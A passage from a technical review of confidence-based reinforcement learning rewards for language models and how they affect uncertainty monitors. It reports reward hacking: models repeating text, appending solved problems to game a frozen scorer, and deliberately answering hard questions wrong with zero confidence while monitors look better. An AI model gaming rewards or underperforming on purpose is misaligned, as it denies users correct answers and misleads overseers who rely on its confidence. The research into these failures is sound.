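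Any of these scores can replace correctness as the reward in GRPO. Suppose six of eight sampled answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia and two name Canberra. Under majority vote, each Sydney answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each Canberra answer gets −1.73, the same as if Sydney were right. When all eight answers are wrong, a correctness reward has no effect, but a self-certainty reward still reinforces the most confident errors because the answers differ in self-certainty.

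### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues work out where majority-vote training leads. They start from the formula for $\pi^*$ used earlier for preference training, which multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that end in the leading answer. An update carried all the way to its optimum changes $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

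The update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.72, so an answer with 60% of the votes rises to 80% after one update, 92% after two, and 97% after three. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong leading answer gains votes just as fast.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them the leading answer is right and has 70% of the votes. On the other 20 it is wrong and has 60%, while the right answer has 40%.

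| Full updates | Accuracy of one sampled answer | Votes for right leading answers | Votes for wrong leading answers | Chance that ten samples all repeat the wrong leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 70% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 77% | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| 3 | 79% | 98% | 97% | 72% |

Accuracy rises because individual answers increasingly match the majority answer. Accuracy can never exceed 80%, which is how often the majority answer was right at the start.

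The theorem assumes that the same answer leads at every step and that each update makes some minimum progress towards its optimum. Under these assumptions, the probability of the leading answer converges to 1. Responses that reach this answer keep their original proportions to one another, so the model can still vary its wording and reasoning. In the limit, the semantic entropy of the final answers is zero, but token entropy remains positive.

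In real training, each step moves only part of the way to the optimum. If a step covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, it eventually multiplies the probability left for other answers by $1 - \eta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. At $\beta = 1$, that factor is 0.37 for full updates but 0.94 when $\eta$ is 10%. The theorem gives the rate as $e^{-1/\beta}$, but according to its proof, this holds only when every update reaches the optimum.

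The assumption that the leading answer stays the same is plausible with many samples, but less so with few. If an answer has 60% of the probability and a single rival has the rest, the rival wins a vote of eight samples outright 17% of the time, and another 23% of votes are ties. He and colleagues tested the assumption on four mathematics problems with 1,024 samples per step. The leading answer never changed. Its share began between 7% and 15% and passed 98% within 50 steps on all four problems, so a "majority" answer can start with a small share, as long as it is larger than any other answer's.

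The full proof covers only majority vote. He and colleagues sketch a proof for the entropy and probability rewards and note that self-certainty needs separate analysis. The average log probability meets the condition, described earlier, under which a single temperature can undo the change, because the reward gaps among responses of equal length are proportional to the gaps in log probability.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

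He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority vote as the reward, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first it matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers. Then its test accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Its entropy also fell faster than the copy's.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples per question and a KL penalty, for majority vote and for four rewards based on token probabilities. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. More samples per question made the vote more reliable but the collapse earlier. With 32 samples, the run collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A run that combined the most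 stable settings collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

The theorem, which treats each question separately, explains only part of this. As long as the leading answers stay the same, accuracy levels off at the share of questions whose leading answer was right at the start. That share is 80% in the example above, but it can be lower than the starting accuracy if a wrong answer leads narrowly on many questions. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, correct leading answers would have to lose their lead. This probably happens because all questions share the same weights. A single pass uses each problem only once, so most of the change in a model's answer to one problem comes from training on the others.

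In their comparisons of models, He and colleagues count a model as collapsed when the vote and the answer key assign the same reward to fewer than 1% of its responses. That can happen only if almost every response either agrees with a wrong majority or is a right answer that the majority outvotes. Since the votes are close to unanimous by then, nearly all the responses must be confident errors. Llama 3.1 8B had collapsed by step 40, and agreement between the vote and the answer key was close to zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Agreement stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from another model's worked solutions.

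The failures took three forms, depending on the reward. With self-certainty and majority vote, accuracy declined gradually. With sequence probability, answers became very short, because each extra token can only lower the product of the token probabilities. With token entropy and average log probability, the model repeated itself. Repetition raises these two rewards because they are averages over tokens. If 100 tokens average 0.5 in entropy, adding 100 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 cuts the average to about 0.26 without making the model more confident in the solution.

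### Training on a few problems

He et al. studied sharpening by training the same model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log probability as the reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was correct. In the other three its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

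The model did not collapse when trained on small sets. With 32 or 128 problems, it stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, its accuracy fell. Repeated runs with 32 and 512 problems showed the same difference each time. The researchers suspect that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.

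They then chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was correct, and the samples were converging on wrong answers. Accuracy on two separate competition sets still improved, so He and colleagues consider these rewards safe for adapting a model to a small set of test questions. But that conclusion is based on accuracy on other questions. On the 32 training problems, a monitor based on agreement between samples would end up passing nearly all of the errors.

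### The favourable results

Two papers from 2025 report gains from rewarding confidence. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced RENT, which uses negative token entropy as the reward. They trained six instruction-tuned models on each of five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a control run in which the model was rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

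| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (high-school competition) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

For every benchmark except GSM8K, the model trained on the test questions, without their answers. These test sets are small (AIME has 30 problems and AMC has 83), within the range where He et al. saw no collapse. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT beat the format reward for three of the six models and trailed it for the other three.

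Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that average confidence and accuracy rose together during training. But a monitor depends on confidence tracking correctness from one answer to the next, which these averages don't show. Both averages also rise in the 100-question example, even though the wrong leading answers gain votes along with the right ones. A separate test on untrained models is more useful for designing a monitor. In that test, low entropy in the last part of a response correlated with correctness much more closely than low entropy in the first part, and the entropy of the final answer tokens alone was a poor predictor.

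*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for self-certainty. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with a KL penalty of 0.005. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO trained against correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing programs, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but fell to 8.5% with GRPO.

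On MATH500, self-certainty separated right responses from wrong ones better in the Intuitor model, which was trained directly to increase it, than in models trained with GRPO. But self-certainty was also higher overall after training, so a monitor threshold set before training would have been too lenient.

The scores in that run came from the model in training. When Zhao and colleagues took them from a frozen copy of the original model instead, the model in training learned to exploit the scorer. Around step 100, it began to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score. Responses became much longer and accuracy fell sharply. This result suggests that a monitor that reads confidence from an old copy of the model is no safer than one that reads it from the model in training, once that confidence is the reward.

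### How both findings fit together

A confidence reward can produce both the gains and the collapse because its effect depends on the starting model and the length of training. If a model's leading answers are mostly right, concentrating probability on them usually raises accuracy until they already have most of the probability. Some of the early gain may also come from better formatting and less rambling. Once these gains run out, the reward can still rise if the model becomes more confident in wrong answers, repeats itself or gives shorter answers.

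Intuitor's short training helps explain its results. With 128 problems per update, one pass through its 7,500 problems takes about 59 updates. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty with negative entropy over two passes. Both rewards reached a similar peak accuracy, but accuracy then declined steadily under the entropy reward and held steady under self-certainty. Two passes are far fewer than the 1,000 steps at which He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed.

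The starting model matters just as much. Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded low entropy in instruction-tuned models, and the models' reasoning improved. Zhao and colleagues gave almost the same reward to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that often repeated itself. Its low-entropy responses were the repetitive ones, so the reward favoured repetition, and after a few updates the model produced one character over and over regardless of the question. Prabhudesai and colleagues also warn that overconfidence could cause their method, RENT, to "fail catastrophically".

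He and colleagues turned this dependence into a test. They trained seven models on majority vote and recorded when each one collapsed. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test as they ran it requires labels, although they claim otherwise, because they identify collapse by comparing the vote with correct answers. An operator who could recognize collapse without correct answers would not need labels.

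### The same rewards on code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming problems. The rewards were self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log probability and the gap between the two most likely tokens. The team, which included two researchers who had also worked on Intuitor, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 problems. The same model had been stable under majority vote in He and colleagues' experiments.

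The confidence rewards were competitive early in training. On LiveCodeBench, the entropy reward reached 16.6% at step 30, while GRPO with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100. But scores for all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The table compares the models at about step 100.

| Measure | Early in training | GRPO | Confidence rewards |
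|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 7,300 | 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Trajectory entropy (based on the probability of the written tokens) | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6–36.2 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

The models became much more confident, and their responses were about a seventh as long. In longer runs with 16 samples per question, three of the rewards led to the opposite failure, where responses ran to the 8,192-token limit and had almost no entropy. In this experiment, unlike those in the last section, GRPO barely changed the entropy.

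Jin and colleagues then checked whether each confidence measure still separated working programs from faulty ones at step 105. They used the rank-biserial correlation, which equals $2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$ and so measures ranking directly. All four measures ranked programs better in the GRPO model than in the model trained on self-certainty. In the self-certainty model, confidence had risen for both working and faulty programs, and the gap between them had shrunk. The models trained on the other three rewards showed the same pattern.

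Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics with the same reward. The two experiments differ in task, starting model and length of training, and the code experiment used no KL penalty, so we cannot tell from them which of these differences determines whether training preserves the ranking.

Results were more encouraging with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The self-certainty reward reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, against 34.6% for GRPO, and kept its lead through step 105. On a newer set of problems, both scored about 26%. The model's responses shortened less than under some other confidence rewards, but trajectory entropy still fell towards zero, so the signal's range shrank despite the high accuracy. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a longer response limit, a random reward scored 15.2%, slightly above the best confidence reward at 14.5%.

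Jin and colleagues also tried to undo the damage by training the models with GRPO for 40 more steps. Accuracy reached 15.1% when they started from the self-certainty model at step 50, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but only 12.0% when they started from step 105. Models trained on the entropy reward recovered better, reaching 14.8% from step 105. These figures measure only accuracy, and whether the ranking of confidence scores also recovers remains untested.

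### What a KL penalty can do

The evidence suggests that a KL penalty, the obvious defence, only delays collapse at the usual strength. In He and colleagues' run with majority vote, a penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed the collapse by about 40 steps and made training less steady.

Jin and colleagues used the same coefficient on code. The penalty slowed the growth of confidence and the loss of entropy, but did not stop either. With the penalty, final accuracy was slightly higher for two of the four rewards (14.2% against 13.9%, and 14.1% against 13.3%) and lower for token entropy (12.7% against 13.9%). For self-certainty, accuracy was 13.0% at step 80 with the penalty and 9.3% at step 200 without it, so much of the difference may come from stopping earlier. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty again slowed the collapse without substantially improving accuracy.

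Removing the penalty lowered Intuitor's accuracy only slightly on MATH500, from 61.2% to 59.8%. The drop was larger on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are very different from the training problems. Accuracy there fell from 15.3% to 8.1%.

He and colleagues explain the weak effect by saying that the reward sharpens the model while the penalty pulls it back. A simpler reason is also that the penalty is too small. Their theorem resets the reference to the current model after every update, so the sharpening never stops. A real penalty uses a fixed reference, so the formula multiplies the original odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once. At $\beta = 1$, an answer with 60% of the votes would stop at 80%. At $\beta = 0.005$, the factor is $e^{200}$, and the answer would stop at virtually 100%. Holding it at 80% would take a penalty 200 times as strong, which would hold back correct answers just as much.

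### What a monitor would report at each stage

In the early stage, a monitor that uses the rewarded signal flags fewer answers as training proceeds, and accuracy improves at the same time, which justifies part of the drop. In the 100-question example, a monitor with access to the exact vote shares and a threshold of 65% would flag all 20 questions with a wrong leading answer before training. After one full update it would flag none of them, because their leading answers now have 80% of the votes. The right leading answers have 86%, so a new threshold between 80% and 86% would let the monitor flag the wrong ones again.

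That repair becomes harder as sharpening continues. After three full updates, the shares are 98% and 97%, still in the right order, but telling them apart takes about nine times as many samples as telling 70% from 60%. A semantic-entropy monitor that draws ten samples per question would find all ten in agreement on 81% of the questions whose leading answer is right and 72% of those whose leading answer is wrong. In practice, even the order may be lost, as the results on code show.

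The flag rate keeps falling after accuracy starts to fall. On the code problems, average self-certainty rose from about 24 to more than 30 under the confidence rewards. A monitor that flagged responses below 27 would have flagged a response with average self-certainty early in training and passed one at step 100. If the model reaches the collapse that He and colleagues define, a monitor based on agreement passes almost all of its answers, even though almost all of them are wrong.

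The reward curve gives no better warning, because it is the monitor's own signal averaged over the training questions. Response length and repetition can reveal two of the three failure patterns without any labels. The third, the gradual decline under self-certainty and majority vote, may not affect either, and an operator who has only the confidence scores would see steady improvement.

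## Rewarding a model for being calibrated

The rewards in the last section rise with a model's confidence whether or not its answers are right. A developer who has correct answers can instead reward confidence that matches them, so that optimization pressure helps the monitor. Most such methods train verbalized confidence. The model answers, states how likely the answer is to be correct, and earns a reward that depends on both. The correct answers are essential, because rewarding confidence without them can worsen calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve calibration by rewarding a model's own confidence without labels. On easy science questions, calibration improved with one training algorithm (ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051) and worsened with another (ECE rose to 0.188).

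### Proper scoring rules

The best-known proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average for an honest model, is the Brier penalty. This is the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the average penalty is lowest there. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. DCPO uses the absolute gap, whose average is not always lowest at $q = p$.

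The logarithmic penalty, $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. It has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence receives a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, and one stated with 99.99% confidence receives a penalty of 9.2.

Proper scoring rules also reward ranking, which ECE ignores. The flat model from the first section, which always states 70% and is right 70% of the time, has an average Brier penalty of 0.21. Suppose it learns to distinguish the half of its answers that are right 90% of the time from the half that are right 50% of the time, and states those numbers. Its ECE is zero before and after the change, but its Brier penalty falls to 0.17 and its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.74.

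### A reward for both effort and honesty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier penalty with the usual reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and then states its confidence. Its reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

so a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The expected reward is

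$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

A model that honestly states $q = p$ has an expected reward of $p^2$. Stating any other $q$ lowers the expected reward by $(q - p)^2$, which gives the model an incentive to be honest. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also has an incentive to look for the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and states 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.09. If it states 100%, its expected reward is −0.40. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so giving the best answer with 30% confidence earns the most on average.

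However, the incentive to try harder is weak on difficult questions. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and, for comparison, trained a second copy of the model that was rewarded only for correctness.

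On HotpotQA test questions, accuracy was 39.7% before training, 63.0% after correctness-only training and 62.1% after RLCR. On six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, average accuracy was 53.3%, 53.9% and 56.2%, in the same order. So the calibration term did little or no harm to accuracy. The table compares RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence score from the other models.

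| Signal | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only, probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-only, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness-only, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
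| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's stated confidence was useless to a monitor. Its ECE was 0.37 at 63% accuracy, which is what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence, and it did state between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. The model trained with RLCR gave confidences spread over the whole range.

But the best ranking on HotpotQA came from the correctness-only model's token probabilities, at 0.72. They were badly calibrated, though an operator could correct for that with a new threshold. So on questions like those in training, RLCR's advantage is in calibration. It led in ranking on the other question sets, where it scored 0.68 and no alternative scored above 0.60. Its ECE there was still 0.21, so a threshold chosen on HotpotQA could be far off on new material.

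Results on mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics tests, against 0.78 for a separate classifier trained on the correctness-only model's answers. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, so running it takes a lot of compute. RLCR matched the classifier after supervised training on 500 examples of better uncertainty analyses. However, this version's accuracy on non-mathematical questions fell to 43.8%, because it often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

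Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The method also improved ranking in two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, but AUROC on HotpotQA reached only 0.58 in both.

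### When a wrong answer pays better

RLCR depends on the balance between its correctness and calibration terms. Without the correctness term, an honest model's expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of being right. That is −0.09 even for an answer with a 90% chance of being right, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. When Damani and colleagues trained the correctness-only model on the calibration term alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier penalty and ECE also fell to zero, the best possible score on both.

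Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. It can also occur when the reward includes correctness. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the expected reward for honest reporting becomes

$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. With a 30% chance of being right, the model expects −0.12 if it tries and reports honestly, and 0 if it answers wrongly on purpose and states 0%. With a 90% chance, it expects 0.72 for trying. The reward therefore encourages the model to give up on hard questions and keep answering easy ones.

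To find out which rewards are safe, Tan, Lin and colleagues let a right answer with confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three requirements:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Honest reporting maximizes the expected reward, $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$.
- The expected reward for honest reporting rises with $p$.

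For smooth functions, these requirements lead to a simple test. If honesty is optimal, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $c$ must be zero at $c = p$, so $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$. Rearranging this, and requiring $f$ to rise and $g$ to fall, gives

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} < 0 \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

When the model reports honestly, a small increase in $p$ raises its expected reward at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. This difference is smallest at zero confidence, because $f$ rises and $g$ falls as confidence increases. The only other condition is therefore that a right answer at zero confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one, or $f(0) \ge g(0)$. RLCR barely meets this condition, because both answers earn 0. The doubled penalty fails it, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic penalty fails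 at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer at zero confidence is infinite. Developers can still use it if they give it a small enough weight and keep stated confidence away from zero.

These schemes can also be interpreted in terms of thresholds. If a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, then answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least $t$. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme is a weighted sum of such quizzes over all values of $t$, plus constants. A weight of $2(1-t)$ gives exactly the RLCR reward. In effect, RLCR trains a model to give confidence that is useful to operators with many different thresholds.

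### Evidence that models exploit the flaw

Damani and colleagues found such hacking with a logarithmic penalty in a toy task where the model guessed the next draw from an unknown distribution, but the same penalty did little harm on HotpotQA. Tan, Lin and colleagues then showed that hacking also occurs on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards and split the test questions by difficulty. The table shows accuracy.

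| Questions | Correctness only | RLCR reward | Doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
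| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the doubled penalty cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gives up selectively. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The model no longer answered any of the DeepMath problems correctly.

The formula alone does not predict where this will happen. Accuracy on hard BigMath problems is well below the break-even point of 50%, yet it hardly changed. Perhaps the model learned a single habit of trying or not trying for the whole training set. Accuracy is above break-even on most BigMath problems, while on DeepMath it is near or below break-even at every difficulty level. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave the question open.

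Selective hacking is hard to notice because it makes a monitor look better. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50, and reports these probabilities honestly. Its accuracy is 60% and its AUROC is 0.81. If it then deliberately answers the hard questions wrong and reports 0% confidence on them, its accuracy falls to 45% but the AUROC rises to 0.95. ECE is zero in both cases. The monitor catches all the deliberate errors, but users lose 15 right answers, and the operator would see the loss only by checking accuracy separately on hard questions.

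A developer using a non-hackable reward can still choose how heavily to penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The Brier penalty treats the two alike, while other schemes in the same family penalize one more heavily. Tan, Lin and colleagues tested eight rewards, ordered by how strongly they favour overconfidence, and the trained models' biases mostly followed that order. An operator who worries more about missed errors than unnecessary reviews might prefer a reward that favours underconfidence. But the one furthest in that direction, $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, although it passes the test for non-hackability. It rewards effort on hard questions less than RLCR does (an expected 0.05 instead of 0.09 at $p = 0.3$), which may partly explain the drop.

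### Confidence that bunches at a few values

Even a well-designed reward can only reinforce confidence levels that the model actually states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026, not the CAPO team) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. Leng and colleagues found similar clustering after preference training.

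To see why reinforcement learning struggles to undo this, treat each possible confidence value $c_i$ as an option that the model chooses with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the option's expected reward and $J$ the average over all options, the gradient for the option's logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose the model's answer has a 50% chance of being right, but the model states 95% in 98% of its responses and 50% in the other 2%. Stating 50% is clearly better under the Brier penalty, but the push towards it is about 13 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often. There is also an 85% chance that no response in a group of eight states 50%, in which case GRPO has no 50% response to compare with the others.

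Wang and colleagues report that during RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model mainly shifted its confidence among a few common values. In the final results on eight mathematics benchmarks, however, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the original model. Its confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark, MinervaMath, than on MATH-500, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

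Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and give each one a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one, which average 0.6 over all 50. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, they then select an equal number of responses for every target value. The model learns the confidence targets from all the selected responses but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones.

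| Training | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | General AUROC | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Starting from CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other methods, including DCPO, on both groups of benchmarks without reducing accuracy. But on general questions, CalibSFT alone made ranking worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, even though it nearly halved the ECE. An operator who looked only at calibration would have counted this as a success. The reinforcement learning stage restored the ranking.

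### What a model learns about its own errors

A calibrated model can still make confident errors. If it states 95% confidence on 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on those answers, but a monitor with a 90% threshold passes all 50 errors. A scoring rule rewards the model for using whatever evidence of error it has, but cannot create that evidence. How much this training helps a monitor therefore depends on which errors the model has learned to detect.

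Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained each of ten open models, together with a probe on its final activations, to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training. They defined accuracy on each question as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The loss was based on squared error, as in the Brier penalty, but the training was supervised.

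Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. Afterwards, the correlation between the probe's prediction and accuracy was 0.73. To find out what lay behind this improvement, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with a second quantity, consistency. They defined it as one minus the entropy over the $M$ answer options, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}.$$

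Accuracy and consistency are both high when a model reliably picks the right option, but consistency stays high and accuracy is low when it reliably picks a wrong one. With four options, a model that puts 97% probability on one wrong option and 1% on each of the others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. It never predicted less than 25%, the level of random guessing, even though its accuracy was below that on many questions. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

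The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems were much like those in training, while the medical test topics were new. Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later, and they followed accuracy only on questions similar to the training data.

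Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can estimate from its internal state how consistent its answers to any question would be, but has to learn from examples which topics it gets wrong. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so some confident errors may be impossible to detect from its internal state. Far from its training data, a confidence-trained model would then miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses, which are the ones the model repeats in every sample.

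The experiment's findings may not fully apply to RLCR. The models were small and answered without reasoning, and a model that reasons may notice its mistakes. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so each one predicted its accuracy from before the training. The findings may still explain RLCR's better ranking outside its training domain, since consistency is informative on most questions. A direct test would measure RLCR's AUROC on repeated errors alone.

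### Training errors to vary

Another approach is to change the model's answers so that an existing monitor catches more errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) addresses repeated errors. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD ten times each, about 12% of its errors were identical all ten times.

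They tried two forms of training, neither of which shows the model any wrong answers. In diverse supervised training, the model learns several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question, which a language model has checked for consistent meaning. In diverse preference training, which uses DPO, it learns to prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list of nearly identical ones. When the model knows the answer, more varied wording doesn't change the meaning, so semantic entropy should stay low. When it doesn't know, the more varied wording may lead it to different answers, which raises the entropy.

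The results support this explanation in part. The table averages the AUROC of semantic entropy over three models and three question sets.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.712 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.736 |
| Diverse supervised training | 0.749 |
| Diverse preference training | 0.746 |
| Both diverse methods | 0.761 |

Ordinary supervised training, which uses no paraphrases, produces about half of the total gain. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and diverse supervised training reached only 0.805.

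Supervised training also made the models less accurate on TriviaQA. Llama's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 60.8% with paraphrases and to 55.5% without them. Such losses can inflate the AUROC, because new errors that are easy to detect raise the average even if the monitor catches none of the old ones. Diverse preference training gives cleaner evidence, because it raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816 while leaving Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA almost unchanged, at 69.5%.

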